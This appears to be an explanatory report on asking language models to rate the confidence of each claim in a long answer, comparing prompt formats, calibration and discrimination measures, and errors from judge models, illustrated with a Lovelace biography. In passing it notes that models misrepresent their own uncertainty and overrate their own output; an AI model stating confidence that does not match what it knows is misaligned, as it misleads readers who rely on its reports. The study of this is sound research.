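# Asking language models to rate each claim in a long answer: how prompt formats compare

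## What does it mean for a model to rate its own claims, and what makes a rating good?

Large language models often write long answers that mix true and false statements in the same fluent prose. Claim-level self-rating means asking the model to attach a confidence to each statement it writes, as a number or a word such as "likely", so that a reader can see which statements to check first. The method requires only a request in the prompt, so people can use it with commercial models whose owners release the text but not the internal probabilities. Many versions exist because people can word and time the request in many ways.

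The simpler alternative is one score for the whole answer, and an example shows its limit. Suppose someone asks a model for a short life of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century English mathematician, and gets this:

> Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815, the daughter of the poet Lord Byron. In 1835 she married William King, and they had four children. She translated an article by Luigi Menabrea on the Analytical Engine, and her notes to it, published in 1843, describe a way of computing Bernoulli numbers. She died in Paris in 1852.

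A claim, or atomic claim, is a short, self-contained statement of one fact that a person can check alone. The four sentences hold ten:

1. Ada Lovelace was born in London.
2. Ada Lovelace was born in 1815.
3. Ada Lovelace was the daughter of Lord Byron.
4. Ada Lovelace married William King in 1835.
5. Ada Lovelace and William King had four children.
6. Ada Lovelace translated an article by Luigi Menabrea on the Analytical Engine.
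7. Ada Lovelace's notes to the translation came out in 1843.
8. The notes describe a way of computing Bernoulli numbers.
9. Ada Lovelace died in Paris.
10. Ada Lovelace died in 1852.

Claims 5 and 9 are false (she had three children, and she died in London). The other eight are true.

Suppose the model writes "80% confident" under its answer. That figure is exactly right if it means the share of claims that are true, but misleading here if it means the chance that the whole text is free of error. Either way, the reader can't use it to judge the claim about Paris, because it covers the year of birth as much as the place of death. The reader must either check all ten claims or trust them all. A self-rating for each claim, meaning the confidence the model states in that claim, could, at least in principle, show which two are false.

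### Where the ratings come from

The probability that a model gave to the words it wrote is a poor measure of its confidence in a claim. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) explained that this probability covers the wording as well as the fact. "She died in London" shares probability with "her death came in London" and every other paraphrase, so each version can have a low probability even where the model would never name another city.

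*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by asking the model a second question. The model first proposes an answer, then a new prompt shows it that answer and asks whether it is true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to the word "True". The second question has only two possible replies, however many ways there are to phrase the original answer. In tests on trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, story completion and code, with models of up to 52 billion parameters, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. It was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them. The paper also notes a difficulty specific to self-rating, that models tend to rate their own output as plausible.

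Lin and colleagues instead had the model write out its confidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's success rate on that type of question, given either as a percentage or as one of five words, each covering a fifth of the probability scale. They called the result "verbalized probability", and it worked about equally well in words and in numbers. They expected that models would need such training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, prompted chat models for a confidence without this training. According to the summary in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), a confidence obtained that way can outperform the token probabilities.

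Nearly all of this work concerned short answers, such as a name or a number. Kadavath and colleagues wrote that they ultimately wanted calibrated confidence in long replies, but measuring it required a way to grade a long reply in pieces. Decomposition does this by having a language model split the finished answer into atomic claims and a checker label each one true or false. Min and colleagues introduced it in 2023 with FActScore, a method for grading the factual accuracy of biographies and other long texts. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) applied both P(True) and written ratings to these claims. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had models tag each sentence with a confidence rating as they wrote it.

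The meaning of P(True) has changed slightly. Measuring it in the original sense requires token probabilities. Meyer and colleagues worked without them and use the term for a rating that the model writes in a second call, after the answer.

Sampling agreement is the usual rival to all of these, and it involves no question about confidence at all. One draws more answers to the same question from the same model and counts how many support the claim:

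$$\text{agreement}(c)=\frac{|K_s|}{|K|}$$

Here $K$ is the set of extra answers and $K_s$ the subset that support claim $c$. *Atomic Calibration* used 20 extra answers and had a language model decide whether each one supported the claim. If three of 20 new biographies of Lovelace put her death in Paris, 13 put it in London and four don't give a place, claim 9 scores 3/20, or 0.15, which is a useful warning. But if eight of the 20 date the notes to 1843 and the other 12 give no date, claim 7 scores only 0.40 even though none of them contradict it. A variant in the same paper ignores answers that don't address the claim and divides by the number that support or contradict it, which gives claim 7 a score of 1 and claim 9 a score of 3/16, or about 0.19. Measuring agreement requires many extra calls per answer, but it is a useful baseline for self-ratings because it is based on the model's repeated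 answers.

### The formats

Getting self-ratings for a long answer requires choosing when the model rates, what unit it rates, and what scale it uses. The table shows the end of the Lovelace answer under the main combinations of these choices, with made-up ratings.

| When the model rates | What it rates | Scale | The last sentence in this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| While writing | Sentence | 0–10 | She died in Paris in 1852. (confidence: 6) |
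| While writing | Sentence | 0–1 | She died in Paris in 1852. (confidence: 0.6) |
| While writing | Atomic claim | 0–1 | Ada Lovelace died in Paris: 0.5. Ada Lovelace died in 1852: 0.9. |
| While splitting the finished answer | Atomic claim | 0–100 | Claim 9, died in Paris: 50. Claim 10, died in 1852: 90. |
| After the answer, without splitting | Sentence | 0–10 | Rating for "She died in Paris in 1852": 6 |
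| After splitting the answer | Atomic claim | 0–10 | Rating for "Ada Lovelace died in Paris": 5 |
| After splitting the answer | Atomic claim | P(True) | Probability of "True" for "Ada Lovelace died in Paris": 0.55 |
| After splitting the answer | Atomic claim | Verbal label | Label for "Ada Lovelace died in Paris": "somewhat likely" |

Having the model rate its claims as it writes takes the least extra work, since the text and the ratings arrive together. Zhang and colleagues ask for a score after every sentence, from 0 ("likely incorrect") to 10 ("very likely correct"). The model continues from text that includes these scores, so they may change what it writes next. Meyer and colleagues ask for ratings of individual claims instead. Their prompt requests exactly five atomic claims about a person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The answer then doesn't need to be decomposed into claims,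 but it is a list of facts rather than prose.

Rating claims after the answer is written leaves the text fixed. Researchers like this for comparisons because two models, or two prompts, can rate the same sentences. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model rates a finished answer sentence by sentence, with its earlier ratings in context. The prompts in *Atomic Calibration* take one claim at a time. One gives only the claim, so that no other claim can influence the rating. Another adds the topic, which helps the model identify who or what the claim is about. The claim-only prompt works only if decomposition has made the claim self-contained ("She died in Paris" has to become "Ada Lovelace died in Paris").

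Rating while splitting falls between these. In response to one request, the model lists the claims in the answer and puts a confidence beside each. This avoids making a separate call for each claim, but the model rates each claim with the whole answer and all its earlier ratings in context.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to rate sentences because they need no extra splitting step and people find them easier to read. But a single rating is ambiguous when a sentence makes more than one claim. The last Lovelace sentence makes two claims, only one of them correct, so a reader can't tell whether a rating of 6 means moderate doubt about both or strong doubt about one.

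The scales 0–10, 0–100 and 0–1 differ mathematically only by a constant factor, but whether models use them the same way has to be tested. Verbal labels such as "somewhat likely" have to be converted to numbers before any of the usual measures apply. Lin and colleagues used the midpoint of each word's interval. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists other methods: using values that people assign to each phrase, learning a mapping from a small set of labelled answers, or having a second language model read the phrase in context and pick a number.

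A request can ask how likely a claim is to be true or how sure the model is of it, a distinction the table does not show. The second question can be about the model's own consistency rather than the world. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) put a 0–1 score on each sentence, but they mainly aim for what they call faithful calibration, where the score matches the model's consistency over repeated answers. If a model says in all 20 samples that Lovelace died in Paris and rates the claim 1.0, the rating is perfectly faithful even though the claim is false. The measures below all compare ratings with whether the claims are true.

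### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of claims at that confidence that are true. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the claims it rates 0.8 are true. Discrimination is the degree to which true claims get higher ratings than false ones, regardless of the exact numbers. Wang and Zhang require both of a useful score, and one can change without the other. When Kadavath and colleagues added more worked examples to the prompt for P(True), calibration improved, while discrimination changed much less.

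Write $c_i$ for the rating of claim $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $y_i$ for the truth (1 if true, 0 if false) and $n$ for the number of claims. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the claims into groups with similar ratings and averages the gap between rating and truth over the groups:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

In group $b$ there are $n_b$ claims, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are true, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their mean rating. The Brier score works claim by claim, without groups:

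$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

For both, lower is better and 0 is perfect. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random true claim has a higher rating than a random false one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c_{\text{true}}>c_{\text{false}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{true}}=c_{\text{false}})$$

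Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Some studies grade truth on a scale, because a sentence can be partly right. Zhang and colleagues use a judge model (a language model that checks statements) to grade the truth of each sentence from 0 to 10 against retrieved evidence. The Brier formula still works with these grades in place of $y_i$, and a version of ECE compares the mean grade in each group with the mean rating. AUROC requires true-or-false labels, so these studies report Spearman correlation instead, which compares the order of the ratings with the order of the truth grades. It runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same order).

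All of this can describe single claims or whole answers, and *Atomic Calibration* defines the two separately. Atomic calibration holds if, for every value $\beta$,

$$\Pr(y_i=1\mid c_i=\beta)=\beta$$

so that the rating of each claim carries the right odds for that claim. Whole-answer calibration (the paper calls it "macro") compares one score per answer with the answer's overall factuality, which is the share of its claims that are true. A model can have the second without the first. Let it rate the eight true Lovelace claims 0.75 and the two false ones 1.0. The mean rating is 0.8, the share of true claims is 0.8, and the whole-answer score is perfect, while the two errors carry the highest ratings on the page.

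Real errors seem to cancel in this way too, though less completely. *Atomic Calibration* generally reports larger calibration errors for claims than for whole answers. On biographies by Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the ECE of sampling agreement was 10.0% over single claims and 5.6% once the scores were averaged over each answer. A low ECE for whole answers is therefore weak evidence that the claims inside them are rated well.

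### Ten claims, two sets of ratings

A model might rate each of the same ten Lovelace claims 0.8 when asked in Format X, but rate each true claim 0.95 and each false one 0.7 when asked in Format Y.

| | Format X | Format Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the eight true claims | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Rating of the two false claims | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

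ECE is computed here by grouping claims with the same rating. X has one group, with a mean rating of 0.8 and a true share of 0.8, so the gap is 0. Y has two groups. Eight claims rated 0.95 are all true, a gap of 0.05, and two claims rated 0.7 are both false, a gap of 0.7. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the claims gives Y an ECE of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.18. The Brier score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16 for X and (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.10 for Y. For AUROC, there are 16 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim has the higher rating in all 16 pairs under Y, while the two ratings are equal in every pair under X.

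X is calibrated, but its ratings don't show which claims are wrong, so a reader with time to check two claims has to pick them at random and will catch 0.4 errors on average. Y is miscalibrated, but the same reader could check its two lowest-rated claims and catch both errors, Paris and the four children. However, a reader who takes Y's 0.7 literally will expect most claims with that rating to be true, and a program that deletes every claim rated below 0.5 will keep both errors.

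X is an extreme case of something that any study of ratings has to guard against. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point: a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy yields an ECE of zero and gives right and wrong responses identical scores. A milder version turns up in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a verbal, an internal and a behavioural signal and found ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. Yet the behavioural signal, a consensus measure, had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one. (The ECEs come from pooled data in which each signal had a different set of questions, so the near-tie is itself a loose comparison.)

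Resolution is one part of a standard decomposition of the Brier score, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy. If the claims in each group share one rating, then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability error}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{base rate}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the overall share of true claims. X scores 0 − 0 + 0.16: no calibration error, and no information about any particular claim. Y scores 0.10 − 0.16 + 0.16. It pays 0.10 for being miscalibrated and earns back the largest resolution possible on these claims. The Brier score prefers Y here, but it need not always prefer the format that finds the errors. Ratings of 0.5 for the true claims and 0.4 for the false ones would also have an AUROC of 1, and their Brier score would be 0.23, worse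 than that of X.

The two faults also differ in how easy they are to repair. With enough labelled claims from the same source, one could learn that claims this model rates 0.95 are almost always true and claims it rates 0.7 are almost always false, and relabel the ratings accordingly. Relabelling can't help X, because equal ratings stay equal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows this difference in four models. Their verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, which isotonic calibration (fitting a curve that never reverses the order of the ratings) cut to between 0.005 and 0.032. The AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60, and the paper points out that rescaling doesn't change AUROC if it keeps the order. Because discrimination is harder to obtain than a low ECE, it deserves more weight in a comparison of prompts.

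ECE depends on how one groups the predictions. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, which is sensible with thousands of predictions. With only ten claims, each group would contain a single claim. The ECE of X would then rise from 0 to 0.32 while that of Y stayed at 0.18, reversing the ranking of the two formats.

The Brier score depends on what share of the claims are true. A model that gives every claim the same rating, equal to that share, scores 0.25 if half the claims are true, 0.16 if 80% are and about 0.05 if 95% are. Format Y's 0.10 is good for the Lovelace answer but would be poor for an answer in which 95% of the claims are true, so Brier scores from different models or subjects can't be compared directly.

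AUROC doesn't have this problem with the base rate, but each false claim affects it heavily when there are only a few, as there are in good answers. If Format Y had rated one of its two false claims 0.97, its AUROC would have dropped from 1 to 0.5. Meyer and colleagues collected 100 biography claims with confidence tags and could determine from Wikipedia whether 88 of them were true. Only five were false, which is why they call that part of their study descriptive. Checking errors can also change AUROC substantially. If the checker marked claim 1 false by mistake, Format Y's AUROC would fall to 0.83 even with the same ratings.

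## How is it decided whether a claim is true, and how much error does that add?

Measuring calibration and discrimination requires knowing which claims are true. A long answer has too many claims for people to check them all, so researchers leave most of the checking to language models. These models make mistakes, and every mistake affects the measured quality of the ratings.

Usually, a language model splits the finished answer into atomic claims, a program fetches evidence from Wikipedia or a search engine, and a judge model labels each claim by comparing it with the evidence. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, GPT-4o split and judged the claims, with evidence from Wikipedia and Google Search. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini-2.5-Flash for both steps, comparing about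 25 claims per answer with the subject's Wikipedia article. Zhang and colleagues skipped the splitting and used GPT-4o to grade whole sentences.

Each step can add errors. In the Lovelace answer, the splitter might turn "her notes describe a way of computing Bernoulli numbers" into "Ada Lovelace computed Bernoulli numbers", which is a different claim. It might also add trivial claims, such as "Ada Lovelace was born". Two of these would raise the share of true claims from 80% to 83% without any change in the answer. The evidence may not mention the fact, and even if it does, the judge may misread it.

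Some claims are opinions, such as "her notes were brilliant". Bouchard and colleagues used a model to sort claims into objective and subjective ones, then dropped the subjective ones. In their sentence-level tests they kept every sentence, because a sentence often mixes the two.

### The test sets

Three sets of questions recur in this research. The FActScore questions are requests for biographies of people with Wikipedia articles, some famous and some obscure. The LongFact questions cover a wider range of hand-picked topics. The WildHallucinations questions are about things that users brought up in about a million real chatbot conversations.

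| Test set | Size | False claims, rough estimate for three small models |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 500 people | 37–42% |
| LongFact | 1,140 questions on 38 topics | 12–14% |
| WildHallucinations | about 7,900 subjects | 21–27% |

The estimates in the last column come from the results in *Atomic Calibration* for Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. If a method gives every claim a confidence of 1, its ECE and Brier score both equal the share of false claims. The paper's variant of sampling agreement that ignores answers that don't mention the claim seems to come close to doing this. Its ECE and Brier score differ by at most 0.6 percentage points for every model and test set, so both should be close to the share of false claims.

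The Brier score depends on the share of claims that are true, so giving every claim in a dataset a rating equal to that dataset's share would score about 0.11 on LongFact but 0.23 or 0.24 on the biographies.

Newer models still get many biography claims wrong, at least according to the judge. Bouchard and colleagues report that 21% (GPT-4o) to 35% (GPT-4o-mini) of claims failed the check. On their own set of 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, 26% to 32% failed. Only 35% to 53% of whole biography sentences passed, which is roughly what we would expect if one false claim makes a sentence false. If 72% of claims are true and errors are independent, 52% of sentences with two claims are entirely true, and 37% of those with three. A model can therefore look far more overconfident on the same answer if it rates sentences instead of claims.

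### Checks against human judgment

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, on 312 sentences from 50 WildHallucinations answers. Two people with master's degrees in computer science graded the sentences from 0 to 10, following GPT-4o's prompt. GPT-4o's grades had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the average of the two people's grades, which correlated at 0.91 with each other. This is good agreement, though the comparison slightly favors GPT-4o because an average of two people's grades is less noisy than either person's grades alone.

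A Spearman correlation also does not measure whether the grades are too high or too low overall. A judge that ranked every sentence correctly but graded each one a point too low would have a correlation of 1, yet it would make a calibrated model look overconfident by 0.1. The check therefore supports the study's rank correlations better than its calibration errors.

Graded truth labels can measure something different from the model's rating. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, 0 means completely incorrect, 4 to 6 partially correct and 10 completely correct. "She died in Paris in 1852" has the year right and the city wrong, so its grade should be about 5. But their rating prompt asks how certain the model is that the sentence is correct, not how much of it is correct. A model that detects the wrong city should therefore answer 0, and the metric would penalise it for that. If a sentence contains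 a single fact and the model gives it a 50% chance of being true, the right rating is 5. The grade will be close to 0 or 10, however, so an honest rating adds a Brier penalty of about 0.25. Binary labels on atomic claims avoid this confusion, but they require an extra step that can go wrong.

The second audit had much worse results. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people from the FActScore list. Claude Sonnet 5, which did not see the confidence ratings, labelled each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "insufficient" using up to the first 30,000 characters of the person's Wikipedia article. Meyer and colleagues then checked all 20 "contradicted" labels by hand and changed 15 of them to "supported" or "insufficient". They don't report checking the other labels, so some of the 83 claims that ended up as "supported" may be false.

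When most claims are true, even an accurate judge can be wrong about many of the claims it labels false. Suppose 95 of 100 claims are true and the judge is right 95% of the time on true and false claims alike. On average it will reject 4.75 true claims and 4.75 false ones, so half of its "false" labels will be wrong. For the same judge, that share rises as the answers become more accurate.

The audit also casts some doubt on the published shares of false claims. Before the correction, the judge labeled 20% of Meyer and colleagues' claims false, close to the 21% that Bouchard and colleagues report for GPT-4o on biographies. After the correction, only 5% were false. This is a reason to inspect a sample of the errors in the larger study, though it doesn't show that most of them are spurious, because the two studies used different models and judges.

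The 12 claims with insufficient evidence add further uncertainty. Meyer and colleagues leave them out, which gives a true share of 83 out of 88, or 94%. Counting them as false would give 83%. But a claim missing from Wikipedia may be true, especially if the article continues past the part that the judge saw, so counting it as false can make a justified high rating look overconfident. Leaving such claims out, however, probably removes many obscure details, which models probably get wrong more often. If the other 88 labels are correct, the true share of all 100 claims is between 83% and 95%. Many differences in ECE between prompts are smaller than this 12-point range.

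The same study also found many wrong labels on short answers, which are easier to check. Meyer and colleagues first scored 100 answers per model to questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test, by matching them against a list of accepted answers. The matching marked 14 DeepSeek answers and 12 Sonnet answers wrong, but on inspection four of the 14 and three of the 12 were right. The researchers excluded one more question for both models, about the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed. In one case the official answer was wrong, crediting the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles when he won eight. Correcting the labels raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet, and made the models look considerably better calibrated.

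### What wrong labels do to the measures

Suppose again that 95 of 100 claims are true and that a model rates every claim 0.95, so its ECE is 0. If the judge wrongly rejects five true claims, the measured share of true claims falls to 0.90 and the ECE rises to 0.05. The Brier score almost doubles, from 0.0475 to 0.0925. The model now looks overconfident, although neither its claims nor its ratings have changed. To offset this, the judge would also have to wrongly accept all five false claims.

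A single claim can change AUROC substantially when false claims are rare, as in the Lovelace example. If one of five false claims moves from below every true claim to above every true claim in the ranking, AUROC falls by 0.2. With 50 false claims, the same move would lower it by only 0.02. A difference of 0.1 between two prompts can therefore come from a single claim when there are only five false ones.

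Wrong labels add to this. Let $A$ be the AUROC with correct labels, and let $w$ be the share of "false" labels that the judge has put on true claims. If the judge makes these mistakes regardless of the ratings, and accepts no false claims, then on average

$$\text{measured AUROC}=(1-w)\,A+\tfrac{1}{2}w$$

because a true claim with the wrong label ranks above another true claim half the time. In the example with five false claims and five wrongly rejected true ones, $w$ is 0.5, so ratings that separate true from false perfectly would score only 0.75. With 15 wrong labels out of 20, as in Meyer and colleagues' first pass, they would score about 0.63 (treating all 15 claims as true, although some went to "insufficient").

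Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, work out the case with equal numbers of true and false claims. There, $e$ random label errors among $N$ claims lower an AUROC above 0.5 by about

$$\frac{e}{N}\,(2A-1)$$

Five errors in 100 labels then lower the AUROC of perfect ratings by only 0.05, a fifth of the drop in the unbalanced example. In both cases random errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, and it falls more for good ratings than for poor ones. So noisy labels tend to hide real differences between prompts.

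Errors that aren't random can also make ratings look better than they are. If the judge shares a misconception with the model that wrote the answer, it may accept a false claim that the model rated highly. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, Gemini-2.5-Flash judged its own answers along with those of four other models. The Wikipedia text should limit this problem, since the judge doesn't have to rely on memory, but it can't remove the problem where the text is unclear.

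### SALT, a benchmark without a judge

Amit and colleagues built SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), a benchmark in which every long answer has exactly one correct form. It has 1,748 problems and 54,797 units to check, across six main tasks. These are multiplying two matrices, computing a Kronecker product (another matrix operation), predicting the output of a Python function, deducing truth values from logical formulas, replacing each base in a DNA string with its complement, and listing in order all the colours that a text mentions. A program generates the problems and their correct answers. It then splits the model's final answer into units, such as the entries of a matrix, and compares each with the correct unit at the same position, without using a model to split or judge the answer.

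The labels are exact, but they depend on position. If the correct list of colours is "red blue red green" and a model leaves out the first "red", it writes "blue red green", and all three words count as wrong because each is one place too early. Amit and colleagues tried realigning the two lists before comparing them, and measured accuracy went up, most clearly in the logic task. They kept the strict version for their main results, arguing that a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is often as harmful as a wrong number. That is reasonable for matrices, but in self-ratings it means a model can correctly give a high rating to the claim that the text mentions blue and still get a bad score for confidence.

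SALT tests two kinds of self-rating, P(True) measured from token probabilities and a stated confidence between 0 and 1. It collects both for the whole answer and for each unit, with all the units in a single prompt. Scores based on the token probabilities of the answer itself beat these self-ratings on both calibration and discrimination, by statistically significant margins. The calibration result is less clear because many of the token scores have no natural 0–1 scale and had to be rescaled first, and the rescaling method that gave the lowest ECE used labelled units.

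Even the token scores often failed to identify errors within a single answer. For many models, AUROC among the units of one answer, which is the figure a reader checking a single answer needs, was between 0.45 and 0.7. Pooling units from many answers can hide this failure, since a score may separate easy problems from hard ones without locating any error within them. The same applies to biographies, where a model might rate everything it writes about an obscure person lower.

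The result against self-ratings probably doesn't apply to prose. SALT allows only one wording of each answer, which removes the main weakness of token probabilities in prose. The model also has to rate unusually many units at once, 97 on average for a DNA answer. The errors also differ in kind, because the DNA task needs no biological knowledge beyond a rule in the prompt. A mistake there is a slip in a long procedure, whereas a false claim about where Lovelace died usually comes from missing or wrong knowledge.

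Amit and colleagues also checked whether their ranking of the token-based scores holds on other tests. When they scored whole lines of the SALT answers, the ranking agreed fairly well with the one on AIME, a mathematics competition (Spearman correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE). It agreed weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

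## How well do models rate their statements while writing them?

A model can rate its statements as it writes by putting a number after each sentence of ordinary prose, or by giving its answer as a list of claims with a number beside each. There is little evidence for either format on how good the ratings are when the model has not been trained for the task. Three of the four studies below trained their models before scoring such ratings.

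### Prose with a rating after each sentence

Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for an accurate and informative answer, with the 0–10 score for each sentence inside "confidence" tags so that a program can extract it. The prompt describes only the two ends of the scale, which leaves the interpretation of a 4 or a 7 to the model.

Liu and colleagues wrote a longer prompt with a scale from 0.00 to 1.00. The model puts each sentence inside one pair of tags and its confidence in that sentence inside another. They divide the scale into five bands: very low certainty (up to 0.30), low (to 0.50), moderate (to 0.70), high (to 0.90) and very high. They tell the model to use the full range and to stop as soon as the answer is complete. They also tell it that it has "perfect privileged access" to its internal confidence. This claim is meant to improve the ratings and is not a finding, since the paper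 starts from the observation that models misrepresent their own uncertainty.

A low number means different things on the two scales. A 0 in Zhang and colleagues' prompt means that the sentence is probably wrong, whereas 0.00 in Liu and colleagues' prompt means that the model has very little certainty about it. A model that has no information about whether Lovelace had four children could reasonably write 0.1 on Liu and colleagues' scale and a number above 1 on Zhang and colleagues' scale.

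Language models write from left to right, so each rating depends only on the question, the earlier sentences and their ratings, and the sentence the model has just finished. When the model rates "In 1835 she married William King, and they had four children", it has not yet written about the translation, the notes or her death. If a later sentence mentioned her three children, the model couldn't go back and change this rating. The rating also can't keep a false statement out of the answer, because the model has already written the statement.

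Zhang and colleagues measure ratings in two settings. In free-form tagging, the model writes the answer and the ratings together. In iterative tagging, the model being tested only adds ratings to an answer that the base model wrote without them. It rates the sentences in order, without access to later ones. This imitates rating while writing but keeps the text the same for every model.

Trained models rated their statements about equally well in iterative and free-form tagging. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with two kinds of reinforcement learning. GRPO rewards sampled answers whose ratings match the facts, and DPO learns from pairs of answers that differ only in their ratings, with one set right and the other wrong. On WildHallucinations, the rank correlation between ratings and truth after GRPO was 0.57 in iterative tagging and 0.63 in free-form tagging. After DPO, it was 0.60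 and 0.62. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places, films and companies, it was about 0.63 for both training methods in both settings. The model rates different sentences in the two settings, so even the 0.06 gap after GRPO on WildHallucinations may come from differences in the text.

### An answer in the form of a list

Meyer and colleagues ask the model for a list of five claims with ratings. The model writes the list in order, so when it rates the third claim, its context includes the first two claims and their ratings but not the last two claims.

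*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) adds a reasoning stage before the list of claims. The model first works out what the answer might contain and notes where it is unsure, then writes the claims with their confidences. In the paper's example, the model writes in its reasoning that it has not verified a date, then gives the claim with that date a confidence of 0.3. When it writes the first confidence, its context already contains a rough version of the whole answer, including the doubts.

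This also lets the ratings affect what the reader gets. Liu and Wang drop every claim whose confidence is below a chosen threshold and have the model turn the rest into prose, with the scores still attached. This filter removes true claims with low ratings along with false ones, so the reader loses correct information when the ratings don't separate true claims from false ones well.

### Do models follow the format?

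Zhang and colleagues put their prompt before each question to two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Both models often failed to produce the tags as requested, so the researchers fine-tuned them on answers that already had the tags. They give no failure rate for the original models.

The other two training studies also fine-tuned for format. Liu and colleagues used 1,800 examples per model, and still rewarded well-formed output and penalised faults during the later reinforcement learning. Liu and Wang showed Llama-3.1-8B hand-written examples in the prompt, discarded replies without the right structure, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The model still often wrote claims that were off topic, impossible to check or inconsistent with its own reasoning, even in correctly tagged replies, so they added a round of reinforcement learning to fix this.

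Newer and larger models seem to do better. Meyer and colleagues got all 100 requested claims from DeepSeek Flash, in 20 replies of five claims each. In the same study, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 100 trivia questions and gave a confidence for each answer in a fixed machine-readable format, and the researchers excluded no answers for a broken format. These results are encouraging, but 20 lists is a small sample. A model that broke the format in 10% of replies would still have a 12% chance of producing 20 correctly formatted lists, assuming independent failures. Listing five short claims is also easier than adding a tag after every sentence of a long text.

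Missing tags can bias the measured quality of the ratings. If a program skips untagged sentences, and the model tends to omit tags where its confidence is low, the remaining ratings will look better than they should. In the Lovelace answer, leaving the tag off the last sentence would remove the Paris error from the score.

Fine-tuning removes this problem, but then we can't use the ratings to judge how well the original model would have done with a prompt alone. The examples in all three training studies contained good ratings as well as the right tags, so a model that learns the format from them also learns something about which numbers to write. Zhang and colleagues filled the tags with scores from a fact-check, Liu and colleagues with the agreement among the model's samples, and Liu and Wang with confidences that a larger model had revised after a check of the claims.

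This kind of fine-tuning doesn't seem to teach the scale fully, though. Zhang and colleagues looked at the most probable ratings from their fine-tuned Llama, before any reinforcement learning, for two sentences. For a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the most probable rating was 10 and the second most probable was 0. For a false sentence about a model named MiniGPT4, 0 was the most probable and 10 was second. They think this means the model had not learned that 9 is close to 10. The pattern might also fit a model that treats each sentence as simply true or false. A reader sees only the top rating and can't tell that the opposite one came second.

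### The biography ratings of September 2026

Meyer and colleagues' pilot is the most direct test in this report of a model rating its own claims as it writes them, without being trained to do so. Its mean confidence was 0.919 for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.830 for the five that it contradicted. The AUROC was 0.884, equivalent to rating the supported claim higher in about 367 of the 415 possible pairs of a supported and a contradicted claim.

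The model ranked its claims quite well but used a narrow range near the top of the scale. The mean rating over the 88 decided claims works out to 0.914, while 94% were true, so the model was slightly underconfident on average. The 12 claims with insufficient evidence could reverse that. The ratings for the five false claims were much too high if read literally, because a reader would expect about five in six claims rated 0.83 to be true. One of the five was rated at least 0.90. Checking every claim rated below 0.90 would have caught the other four, but the paper doesn't report how many true claims would also have needed checking.

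With only five false claims, a single claim can change the AUROC a lot. The ratings misranked about 48 pairs of one true and one false claim, and one badly rated false claim could account for all of them. A sixth false claim rated higher than every true one would have lowered the AUROC to 0.74, and there could be such a claim among the 83 counted as true.

Asking for only five claims probably also made the task unusual. A model that gives five, rather than the 25 or so in Bouchard and colleagues' biographies, can choose the facts it is most confident about, and the pilot doesn't show how it would rate the other 20. The paper also doesn't separate discrimination within a list from discrimination between well-known and obscure people.

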